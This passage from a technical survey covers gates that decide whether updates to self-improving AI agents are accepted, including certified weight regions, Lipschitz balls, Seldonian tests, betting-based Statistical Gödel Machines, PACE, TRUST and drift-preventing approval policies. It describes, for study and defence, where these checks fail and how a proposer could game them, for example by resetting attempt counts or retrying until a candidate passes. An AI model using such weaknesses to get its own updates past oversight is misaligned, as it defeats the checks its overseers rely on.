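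In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. Each agent first learned to act safely in one layout, then trained on another with the hazards in different places. The safety columns below refer to the first layout, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

| World | Method | Risky states with a safe top choice | Safe episodes | Success on new layout |
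|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | No constraint | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| | Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | No constraint | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| | Elastic weight consolidation | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, 8×8 | No constraint | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| | Elastic weight consolidation | 79% | 12% | 100% |
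| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The Poisoned Apple rows show that a proof can rule out failures that testing misses. After retraining, none of the agents ate a poisoned apple in the old layout, so a gate based only on observed episodes would have passed them all. But agents retrained with two of the methods no longer made the safe choice in 7% of risky states, which they happened not to visit.

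A runtime filter could have blocked the unsafe moves. Anisimov and colleagues object that a filter can hide that the agent has forgotten how to act safely. This matters most if the filter might fail or someone might remove it. For the shop's refund rule, a protected refund tool is still much easier to verify.

The guarantee requires a finite list of states and an agent that always takes its top choice, whereas language models usually sample their replies at random. It also covers only the old layout, so the agent may fall into holes while it learns the new one. It doesn't ensure that the agent can still do its old task. In the 4×4 Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt's agents stayed safe in the old layout but reached the goal in only 90% of runs.

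### The Lipschitz ball

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tests a simpler region, a ball around the incumbent's weights $\theta_0$. Scrivens proposes it as an alternative to gates that classify updates as safe or unsafe, because their errors add up. The *margin* $m$ is the distance between the incumbent's behaviour and a violation, such as the smallest gap between a robot and an obstacle. The *Lipschitz constant* $L$ limits how much the behaviour can change per unit of change in the weights. The gate accepts new weights $\theta$ if

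$$\|\theta - \theta_0\| < r, \qquad r = \frac{m}{L}.$$

Behaviour then changes by at most $L\|\theta - \theta_0\|$, which is less than $m$, so no accepted update can use up the margin. In the one-weight example, the output $2w$ changes by 2 for each unit of $w$, so $L = 2$. The incumbent's output is 2 and the limit is 3, so the margin is 1 and the radius is 0.5. The gate accepts $w$ below 1.5, as before. With many weights, a ball is usually more restrictive than a well-chosen box, because the most sensitive direction limits the radius in every direction.

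Scrivens tried this on a controller with 240 weights that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. The ball had a radius of 0.0073, and all 200 random changes inside it were safe. The gate took 0.01 milliseconds per check, compared with 410 milliseconds for a simulation. But it would have accepted fewer than one in a million random changes of the size used to test the classifiers. It accepted 500 out of 500 only after Scrivens made the changes about 30 times smaller. Its guarantee also covers only a fixed list of 100 start and target positions.

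In that test, Scrivens estimated $L$ by sampling changes and multiplying the largest observed effect by 2.5. For controllers with up to 17,408 weights, Scrivens also derived constants mathematically, so the guarantee holds unconditionally for the listed scenarios. The derived constants are far more conservative, and at the largest size they shrink the radius by a factor of about 770.

*Ball chaining* lets updates move the weights further than a single ball allows. After a series of accepted updates, the gate runs the full safety test on the best version found, measures its margin and constant, and draws a new ball around it. Chaining ten balls improved the robot's performance by about 10%, but in the run reported in detail, the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 as training pushed the robot closer to the obstacles. In a simulated arm without obstacles, the margin grew.

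When Scrivens added obstacles to the arm's workspace, one run in five accepted six unsafe updates in 400 checks. The proof rules out accepting unsafe updates if the margin and constant are correct, so the estimated constant was probably too low. All the results for language models below also depend on estimated constants.

### GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B

Both language-model experiments used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters, the added matrices had 147,456 weights. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* counts a version as safe if its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is less than twice the starting value. All 50 random changes inside the ball passed this test.

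This is weak evidence for the formula. Dividing the margin of 16.31 by the estimated constant of 0.168 gives a radius of about 97, but the experiment capped the radius at 2.53. Even outside the capped ball, 92 of 100 changes passed. Perplexity is also a poor measure of safety, because a model can explain how to commit fraud in fluent English.

The second model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters. About 1.26 million parameters, all in the adapters, were trainable. The full safety test consisted of ten adversarial prompts. Of the 200 training steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball and needed no test. The other 42 triggered the full test, passed it, and became the centres of new balls. The weights moved 234 times the radius of a single ball, and the process took about a fifth as long as testing every step would have.

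Scrivens then repeated the run with 50 prompts. The ball accepted a similar share of steps, 151 out of 200, but 20 of the 49 full tests failed, and the final model was unsafe by the stricter test. Scrivens concludes that the mechanism works with any safety test, but this is hard to reconcile with the unsafe final model. If the gate had discarded every failed step and the radius had been valid, the final model would have been safe, so either the run kept failed steps or the radius was too large.

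Another difficulty is that the margin of 1.0 in this experiment appears to be the share of prompts the model handled safely. That share jumps when a single answer changes from a refusal to compliance, but a Lipschitz constant applies only if behaviour changes gradually. Estimating the constant from small changes in the weights could easily miss such a jump.

Derived constants would remove the dependence on sampling, but the certified ball would be very small. For a model with the dimensions of Qwen-7B, the theory paper's formula for LoRA updates gives a ball that covers about 2.3 training steps. The gate would need a full safety test every two or three steps, which would remove most of the benefit of certifying a region.

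### Reusing earlier proofs

An update outside the certified region needs a new proof, and researchers have recently studied how much of an old proof can be reused when verifying neural networks. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that divides a problem into cases according to which neurons are active. It records combinations that can't occur and skips them when it checks a narrower question about the same network, which makes verification up to 1.9 times faster. But the method assumes fixed weights, and a combination that was impossible for the incumbent may be possible for the candidate.

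Another method stores a *template*, a range of values at a middle layer for which the verifier has already proved the output safe. If a new question leads to values inside that range, the verifier can stop at that layer. A template should also remain valid after an update that changes only earlier layers, because the proof concerns the later ones. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that the benefit varies widely and that templates sometimes slow verification down. Their tool, which decides when to use templates, was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method. Their study of the limits used networks of seven layers with 200 neurons each, which are far smaller than a language model.

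*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes a way to compute a box containing all the weights that training could produce if up to $k$ examples in the dataset were different. If that box lay inside a certified safe region, a proposer that could tamper with at most $k$ examples could not push the model out of the region. The interval calculations also have to follow every training step, so looseness is again a concern.

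### Which properties can be certified

Even with faster verification, it would remain unclear whether "harmless" can be a property of weights. The methods above require a formula that a computer can bound over a whole region, such as accuracy on labelled examples or the top choice in each listed state. Harmlessness in open conversation has no such formula, and nobody can list all the conversations. A designer could certify the score that a second model gives to the replies, but the bounds would have to pass through both models and every word generated, and the certificate would establish only that the replies score well on the second model.

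Harm also depends on things outside the weights. When a shop's model writes "refund approved" in a test environment, it does no damage, but the same words lose the shop money if the harness turns them into a payment. A weight certificate therefore holds only for particular inputs and a particular use of the outputs, so editing the prompt or the tools can invalidate it.

Certified regions are more promising for small learned components with a narrow task. The runtime in *Falsifiable Release Gates*, for example, relies on a learned risk score that its proofs don't cover. If the shop had a small model of this kind, it could require every retrained version to flag each of 500 known fraud cases. Interval bounds can check this for each case individually, without averaging or statistical error. The certificate would not cover kinds of fraud that aren't on the list.

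## Statistical guarantees for accepted updates

Certified regions don't yet cover most changes to a large model, so a gate usually has to test those changes instead. A statistical gate runs the candidate on a sample of cases and accepts it only if the results would be very unlikely for a candidate that lacks the required property. The gate can still accept a candidate that lacks the property, but the designer limits the probability of this error in advance. Some gates apply the limit to each update separately, and others apply it to a whole sequence of updates.

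### Separate data for choosing and testing

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that uses a log of an agent's past runs to look for a better *policy*, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The user sets a lowest acceptable performance $\rho_-$ and an error probability $\delta$. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy with expected performance below $\rho_-$ must be at most $\delta$.

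The algorithm puts a fifth of the runs into a training set and the rest into a test set. It uses the training set to pick a single candidate that seems likely to pass. It then uses the test set to calculate a *lower confidence bound*, a figure that exceeds the candidate's true performance with probability at most $\delta$. If the bound is at least $\rho_-$, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the incumbent stays in place.

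The split matters because a search favours candidates that did well by chance on the data it used. If the algorithm tested two bad policies on the same data, the probability that at least one passed could be as high as $2\delta$, and a real search compares far more than two. Choosing the candidate without the test data keeps this bias out of the test.

The algorithm can test the candidate without running it. It reuses recorded runs of the incumbent and weights each one by how much more or less likely the candidate would have been to take the same actions. If the candidate is twice as likely as the incumbent to take each of three recorded actions, that run counts eight times. This is useful when even a trial of a bad policy would be harmful.

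Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a small grid world, on advertising data from a large company, and on Mountain Car, a standard simulation of a car with a weak engine climbing a hill. The strictest version, which makes no extra assumptions about the data, approved improvements in Mountain Car with 900 runs. Versions that used approximate bounds needed fewer, in some cases only 50. With a permitted error rate of 5%, bad policies passed in fewer than 0.6% of the Mountain Car trials and in none of the other trials. All versions assume that the environment stays the same after the test.

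Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the approach from performance to any measurable kind of bad behaviour. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the solution the algorithm returns, and $g$ is the user's chosen measure of bad behaviour, where positive values are unacceptable. The user has to recognise bad behaviour when it occurs, but doesn't need to know how often each possible solution would cause it.

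In one experiment, the algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, and $g$ measured any increase in low blood sugar. A standard learning algorithm often proposed policies that increased low blood sugar, even though its reward function penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. This is a reason to test a self-updating agent's safety property separately instead of including it in the score. The framework doesn't prevent harms that the user never considered.

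Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied this design to the weights of language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They used human comparisons of replies to train a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate *cost model* to score harmfulness. They then fine-tuned each language model for helpfulness under a deliberately pessimistic limit on cost. Each fine-tuned model passed the final test only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost, calculated on held-out prompts, was within the limit.

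In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the method never returned a model that was unsafe by this measure. This is modest evidence, because 30 independent trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Every candidate also passed the method's safety test, so the trials couldn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. Another experiment tightened the limit in steps, with one run at each of five settings. The new method met all five limits, while an earlier method without the safety test exceeded the two strictest.

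The guarantee covers the cost model's average score, so replies scored as very harmless can offset a few harmful ones. If the cost model scores some kind of harm inaccurately, the test will also be inaccurate for that harm.

### Copying the incumbent where data are scarce

Returning "No Solution Found" discards the whole candidate, even if the evidence is weak for only a few situations. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, keep the incumbent's behaviour in those situations and change it elsewhere. Their algorithm counts how often each action $a$ appears in each state $x$ in the log. If the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the incumbent. Among the other actions, the algorithm can choose the one it estimates from the log to be best.

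Suppose the shop's logs contain thousands of questions about delivery but only three requests for refunds to gift cards. The candidate could learn a new way of handling delivery questions, but it would handle refunds to gift cards exactly as the incumbent does, including any faults.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy falls short of the incumbent by at most

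$$\frac{4V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|X||A|2^{|X|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{predicted gain},$$

where $V_{max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The bound is very loose. In a world with 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $V_{max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes about 33 million observations of each action in each state. Laroche and colleagues treat $N$ as a setting to tune, so in practice the evidence for safety comes from experiments.

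They repeated those experiments on 100,000 random datasets, and the method beat its competitors on both the average result and the worst 1% of results. A looser variant, which may use a rarely seen action less often than the incumbent but never more, was usually better and safer still, although the proof doesn't cover it.

Counting states is hard for an agent that holds conversations, because the same conversation rarely occurs twice. Laroche and colleagues handled a continuous navigation task by estimating counts from similar states. A shop doing this would have to decide which conversations are similar, and a mistake could let the candidate change its behaviour where there is no relevant data. The 2015 weighting method is hard to use for long conversations because, as Laroche and colleagues point out, the data it needs grow exponentially with the number of steps. A team that can run both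 versions on new test cases avoids both problems.

### An error budget for the whole sequence

An agent that updates itself every night needs a guarantee that covers many updates. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) includes a version of its algorithm that runs repeatedly, and originally stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this bound to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and provides no guarantee from then on.

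Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, solve this by making the test stricter at each attempt. Their design, which they revised in September 2026, replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. Let $U(s)$ be the expected score of version $s$ on a fixed source of test cases, with scores between 0 and 1. At attempt $k$, the incumbent is $s_k$, the candidate is $c_k$, and the true gain is

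$$\mu_k = U(c_k) - U(s_k).$$

The gate can accept the candidate only if it rejects the *null hypothesis* that the candidate does not improve on the incumbent ($\mu_k \le 0$). Accepting an equally good candidate therefore counts as an error, as does accepting a worse one.

Each attempt follows a fixed order:

1. The proposer generates candidates and can compare them on development data as often as it likes.
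2. The gate picks one candidate and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. The gate reserves an error level $\alpha_k$ from the budget before it sees any results.
4. It runs both versions on fresh cases and records the difference in score for each case.
5. It installs the candidate if the evidence is strong enough and keeps the incumbent otherwise. Either way, $\alpha_k$ is spent.

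Running both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because a hard case lowers both scores. The cases have to be fresh because the proposer may have adapted the candidate to the old ones. Failed and interrupted attempts count towards $k$. If a restart reset $k$, a proposer could keep retrying at the most generous level until a candidate passed.

The levels must add up to no more than the total budget $\delta$. One suitable choice is $\alpha_k = \delta/[k(k+1)]$. Each term equals $\delta/k - \delta/(k+1)$, so the first $K$ attempts use $\delta - \delta/(K+1)$ in total, which always leaves some of the budget for later attempts.

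The proof that this limits the total error is short. Let $H_k$ be the event that candidate $k$ is no improvement, and $A_k$ the event that the gate accepts it. The gate froze the candidate before it drew the test cases, so whatever happened earlier, a candidate that is no improvement passes with probability at most $\alpha_k$. The probability that at least one of several events occurs can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the *union bound*. Therefore

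$$\Pr\Big(\bigcup_k (H_k \cap A_k)\Big) \;\le\; \sum_k \Pr(H_k \cap A_k) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k\Big] \;\le\; \delta.$$

Later candidates can depend on earlier results in any way. If the scoring rule and the source of cases stay the same, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every accepted update is a real improvement, so the score never falls. Unlike the Gödel machine's theorem, this result doesn't show that accepting an update is better than waiting for another one.

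The certificate also covers only what the gate tested. Testing a trained model provides evidence about those weights but not about the training procedure that produced them. To approve a new training procedure, the gate would have to run the old and new procedures several times each and compare the results.

### The betting test

An ordinary statistical test requires the tester to fix the number of cases in advance. A tester who checks the result after every case and stops as soon as it looks good will accept bad candidates far more often than the stated error rate. This is a drawback for a gate, because stopping early could save many evaluations when the candidate is obviously better.

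An *anytime-valid* test allows repeated checks. The version that Wu and colleagues describe works like a series of bets on the candidate. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of it on each case. If $X_i$ is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on case $i$, the wealth after $n$ cases is

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i).$$

The gate accepts the candidate if the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$, which is 40 at the first attempt, where $\alpha_1 = 0.025$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a case that only the candidate gets right multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a case that only the incumbent gets right halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Ten wins in a row are enough for the candidate to be accepted at the first attempt, and any losses have to be made up by further wins.

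If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the average of $X_i$ is at most zero, so the bets are fair or unfavourable and the expected wealth never exceeds 1. This also holds for a gambler who stops on reaching 40, so the chance of ever reaching 40 is at most 1 in 40. The general result, *Ville's inequality*, is that the probability of ever reaching $1/\alpha_k$ is at most $\alpha_k$, however often the gate checks.

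The choice of $\lambda$ affects how quickly a good candidate passes, but not the guarantee. Large bets increase the wealth quickly when the gain is large, but can reduce it when the gain is small. The gate can divide its initial wealth among several fractions and use the total, provided it fixes the division beforehand. The guarantee would not hold if the gate reported only the fraction that turned out to have won the most.

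### The cost of one update

Suppose the shop scores a conversation as 1 if the agent resolves the request and 0 if it doesn't. Each paired difference is then −1, 0 or 1, and a true gain of 0.05 means 5 more resolved requests per 100 conversations. The shop sets a total budget of 5%, with $\alpha_k = 0.05/[k(k+1)]$, and wants a candidate with this gain to pass 90% of the time.

Wu and colleagues give a formula for a simpler test with a fixed number of pairs $n$. It accepts the candidate if the average observed difference exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)/n}$. If the true gain is $\mu$ and the permitted probability of missing it is $\beta$, it is enough to have

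$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

For the shop, $\mu = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$. At the first attempt, $\ln(1/0.025) = 3.69$ and $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$, so

$$n > 800 \times (1.921 + 1.517)^2 \approx 9{,}456.$$

With that many pairs, the observed gain must exceed about 2.8 points. The true gain is 5 points, so a sample can understate it by up to about 2.2 points and still pass.

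| Attempt | Error level | Wealth needed in the betting test | Pairs sufficient for the fixed-size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 40 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 14,700 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 202,000 | 20,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 20 million | 25,200 |

The significance level at the hundredth attempt is about 5,000 times as strict as at the first, but the number of pairs required only doubles because it depends on the logarithm of the level. The size of the gain matters much more. Detecting a gain of 1 point instead of 5 would require about 236,000 pairs at the first attempt.

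These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary. The formula allows for the noisiest possible differences, but two similar versions of an agent agree on most conversations, so a test that accounts for this can use fewer pairs. Even then, the shop may be able to run only a few attempts a month, and a gate that does less testing as attempts continue becomes less likely to accept good updates.

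### Experiments with the Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues first tested the gate on a problem small enough that the right decision on every update is known. The system estimates the area under 36 curves by dividing each into 8 to 64 intervals, and an update changes the number of intervals. The system's score is the share of the 36 estimates that fall within a set tolerance. One policy only screened candidates, comparing the current and candidate versions on 8 sampled cases and accepting any candidate that scored higher. Two others also required those candidates to pass a betting test, one at a constant 5% level per test and the other with a shrinking share of a 5% total budget. Each policy was run 2,000 times, for 40 rounds each time.

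The table gives the results for a tolerance of 0.001.

| Policy | Runs with a wrong acceptance | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.50% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Constant 5% level per test | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Total budget of 5% | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

The gate with a total budget eliminated wrong acceptances but needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone. Every run with a wrong acceptance under screening had accepted an update that lowered the score. But the total budget improved the final score by less than 2 points, and the simpler gate with a constant level did slightly better with fewer evaluations. At a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone made no errors and reached the same final score as the other two gates, using about a third as many evaluations as the gate with a total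 budget.

In a second set of simulations, candidates were randomly beneficial, neutral or harmful. The total budget reduced the share of runs with a wrong acceptance from 3–4% under constant-level testing to 0.2% or less, but it also had a lower final score and used more pairs in all four settings. In one of them, it accepted 5.03 good updates per run and used 7,135 pairs, compared with 5.36 updates and 5,960 pairs for the constant level. In a setting where the largest available gains were smaller, it accepted 0.32 good updates per run, compared with 1.30 for the constant level.

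Nearly all the errors that the total budget prevented were acceptances of neutral updates. Constant-level testing accepted a harmful update in at most one of the 2,000 runs in each setting. These results don't support using a total budget when the only aim is a higher score. The argument for one is strongest when a single bad update would do serious harm, or when the sequence is so long that a 5% risk per bad candidate makes at least one error nearly certain.

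The last experiment used a real learning system, a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each of two rounds, the experimenters trained three copies of the incumbent further, each at a different learning rate, and picked the one that did best on development images. They then compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of about 50,000 images.

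In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent was right on 954. This was a gain of 11.9 points, so the gate installed the candidate. In the second round, the candidate had scored 0.43 points higher on the development images, but only the candidate was right on 401 draws and only the incumbent on 405, so the gate kept the incumbent. A final check on 12,804 other images supported both decisions. The accepted update had raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected one would have added 0.04 points.

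This is a useful demonstration that the procedure can run from start to finish, but two decisions are too few to estimate long-run error rates. A constant-level test would also have rejected the second candidate. The certificate covers accuracy only on that pool of images. In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues also stopped counting some earlier results as certified, because they had reported accepting updates whose plotted confidence bounds did not meet their own gate's standard.

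### Gates for language-model harnesses

Two gates from 2026 apply betting tests to agents that edit their own prompts and tools, and each relaxes the total error budget in a different way. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) limits the error at each decision to 5% but gives no guarantee for the whole run. Its test ignores cases where both versions are right or both are wrong, and bets half its wealth on each remaining case.

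The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models that answered school mathematics and science questions. In one test, the experimenter planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it was a real improvement among many useless edits. A *greedy* gate, which keeps any edit that raises the score on the same 40 questions, accepted this improvement, but 30–42% of the edits it accepted were not improvements. PACE accepted only the real improvement in each of five runs and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy gate because it stopped early. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of cases made the same choices, so the benefit of repeated checks here was fewer evaluations. When there was no large improvement to find, the greedy gate still accepted 13–21 edits per run, while PACE accepted almost none.

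ZayxShawn argues that a correction across the whole run is unnecessary, and reports that one such correction was so strict that it sometimes missed the real improvement. Five correct acceptances are too few to show that errors won't accumulate over a long run. A run that tests 100 useless edits could accept about five of them under the method's guarantee.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the share of accepted updates that are bad. If $R$ is the number of accepted updates and $F$ is the number of those that lower the true score by at least a tolerance $\varepsilon$, their gate, TRUST, ensures that

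$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F}{\max(R,1)}\right] \le q.$$

One mistake is a smaller share of ten acceptances than of two, so the gate can use a less strict test after each acceptance. A language model reads each proposed edit and gives more of the error budget to promising ones. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because the gate fixes the amount for each edit before testing it and never exceeds the total budget.

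Gao and colleagues compared gates over 30 rounds with two language models on three benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks consist of questions about texts and the third of programming problems. The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and benchmark. The two total-budget gates follow the original Statistical Gödel Machine and use different confidence bounds.

| Gate | Gain in test score | Accepted updates that were no improvement |
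|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
| Total budget, Hoeffding bound | 2.8 points | 0% |
| Total budget, Bernstein bound | 0 points | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% |

The total-budget gates accepted a combined three updates across all runs. This isn't surprising, because with only 200 validation examples, an edit would need to gain more than 19 points to pass the fixed-size test described earlier, even at the first attempt. TRUST improved the final score only slightly more than the greedy gate did, but its score rarely fell along the way.

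TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. The experimenters set $q = 0.30$ and $\varepsilon = 0.10$, which allows up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lower the score by 10 points or more. Tolerated losses could also accumulate over many updates. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the same validation examples, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the correct size of that correction from data. This guarantee may be acceptable for a score on reading questions, but a rule against unchecked refunds needs a different test.

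### Showing that failures are rare

For a safety rule, the shop has to show that the rate of violations is below an absolute limit. The null hypothesis is now that the candidate breaks the rule at a rate of $p$ or more. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no violation in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To reject the null hypothesis at 95% confidence, the shop needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

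To show with 95% confidence that an update's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. For a limit of 1 in a million, they need about 3 million. Allowing one failure raises the requirement for the 1 in 10,000 limit to about 47,400 trials, and testers must decide to allow it before they start. Adding trials after a failure until the results look acceptable would break the guarantee.

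Those figures apply to a single update. With the budget of $0.05/[k(k+1)]$, the first attempt needs about 36,900 trials without a failure, and the hundredth needs about 122,000.

The test also rejects many candidates that meet the limit. A candidate that fails once in 20,000 conversations fails half as often as the shop allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. To pass 90% of the time, a candidate's failure rate has to be about 1/28 of the limit.

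*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact binomial version of this calculation to the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. In the paper's example, the model gave no harmful replies at one output randomness setting and four at a higher setting. A test result can therefore stop applying even if an update changes only that setting.

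They also developed a way to find harmful replies that are too rare to appear in a sample. Their algorithm searches the model's possible replies word by word, favouring harmful ones, and adds up the exact probabilities of those it finds. This total can't exceed the true probability of harm, so a gate could reject a candidate whose total is over the limit without any statistical error. A low total doesn't justify acceptance, because the search may have missed other harmful replies.

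These calculations all assume that the trials are independent and scored correctly. If the shop runs 300 scripted conversations 100 times each, it gets 30,000 results but has tried only 300 situations. If the judge overlooks a kind of violation, a larger sample won't reveal it. A judge that wrongly reports a violation in 1 of every 1,000 good conversations would raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 trials, and people would have to review every alarm before the shop could say that there were no failures.

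### Averages, new conditions and rare disasters

An update can improve average safety while making the most harmful cases worse. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) gives an example with a small Qwen model before and after safety training. The average harm score fell from 0.430 to 0.350, while a score for the most harmful part of the distribution rose from 0.707 to 0.738. A gate that tested only the average could accept this change with a valid certificate. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit extreme losses.

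In the shop, a candidate might resolve 5% more requests but pay out a ruinous refund once in every 10,000 conversations. A test with 9,456 pairs would contain no such refund 39% of the time. If one did appear, it would count as a single failed conversation in the score, and the gains elsewhere would easily outweigh it.

Giving the disaster its true weight makes the average more meaningful but much harder to measure. Suppose one ruinous refund is as bad as 10,000 unresolved requests. The test requires differences between −1 and 1, so the shop has to divide every score by 10,000, and the gain of 0.05 becomes 0.000005. By the same formula, the first attempt would need almost a trillion pairs. Tests that adapt to the spread of the scores could use fewer pairs, but would still need enough conversations to estimate how often the disaster happens. A separate limit on disasters, with its own test,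 is more practical.

A certificate also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose the shop certifies a violation rate below 1 in 10,000 on typed conversations and later lets customers phone the agent. If 1% of requests come by phone and the agent skips the identity check on all of them, the true rate is 1 in 100. Chittepu and colleagues warn that their guarantee can weaken as users change how they phrase requests or try to evade detection. The update itself can cause such a change, for example if a more generous agent attracts people looking for easy refunds. An attacker who finds one conversation that works can also repeat it, so the failure rate among ordinary customers is a poor guide to losses from fraud.

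An update with a valid certificate may still fail too often. If the agent handles 10,000 conversations a day, a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 means about one violation a day. That may be tolerable if the average refund is 40 dollars, but not if a single violation could empty the shop's account. Testing can't easily establish that such a violation will never happen, but the shop could make it impossible by putting a fixed cap on refunds in code that no update can change.

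## What repeated updates do to statistical guarantees

A gate can limit the error in each test and still let a system deteriorate over a long series of updates, because the small losses it permits can add up. Capping the total error across the series leaves a smaller error allowance for each new test, which makes good updates harder to approve. Statisticians who study drug trials and medical software have known about both problems for years.

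### Small losses that each pass

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines how an automatic procedure could approve updates to diagnostic models, which manufacturers can change far more easily than drugs. Under the paper's rule, a candidate is acceptable if it is at most a margin $\epsilon$ worse than its comparator on every measure and better on at least one. This is stricter than plain non-inferiority, which doesn't require any improvement.

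Suppose the shop uses a small model to flag fraudulent refund requests, and the gate has a margin of 5 points. The model catches 90% of fraudulent requests and clears 90% of honest ones. The next version catches 2.5 points fewer fraudulent requests but clears 1.25 points more honest ones, and the version after that does the reverse. Each version passes when the gate compares it with the one before. After two updates both figures are 88.75%, and if the pattern continues, both are 77.5% after 20.

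All of these decisions were correct under the rule, so larger samples would not have prevented the decline. Statisticians call this kind of decline *bio-creep*, a name from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

Comparing each update with the original model would have stopped the decline at the second update, which is worse than the original on both measures. But this comparison doesn't protect later improvements. If the model later improved to 97% on both measures, a candidate at 91% would still pass, and most of the gain would be lost.

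### Comparison with every approved version

Feng and colleagues' own policies require a candidate to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far. The gate tests the candidate against each version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. To be wrongly approved, an unacceptable candidate would have to pass the test against the first version it falls short of, so the chance of a wrong approval is no higher than the error level of a single test, however many versions there are.

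One of these policies limits the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent time steps. The simulations used a limit of 0.2 and a window of 15 steps. The other policy allows more bad approvals when the model is improving. It divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of *benchmarks*, which are versions that tested as strictly better than the previous benchmark. If it used the number of approvals instead of benchmarks, a manufacturer could game the ratio by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

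Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. In one, the proposals followed the same pattern of trade-offs as the fraud example. In another, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternated between 10 steps of decline and 10 of improvement. In a third, every proposal was 4 points better than the current model. The table shows sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model detects.

| Policy | Trade-offs: final | Decline and improvement: final | Steady gains: average over the run |
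|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | uninformative model | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Limit on bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
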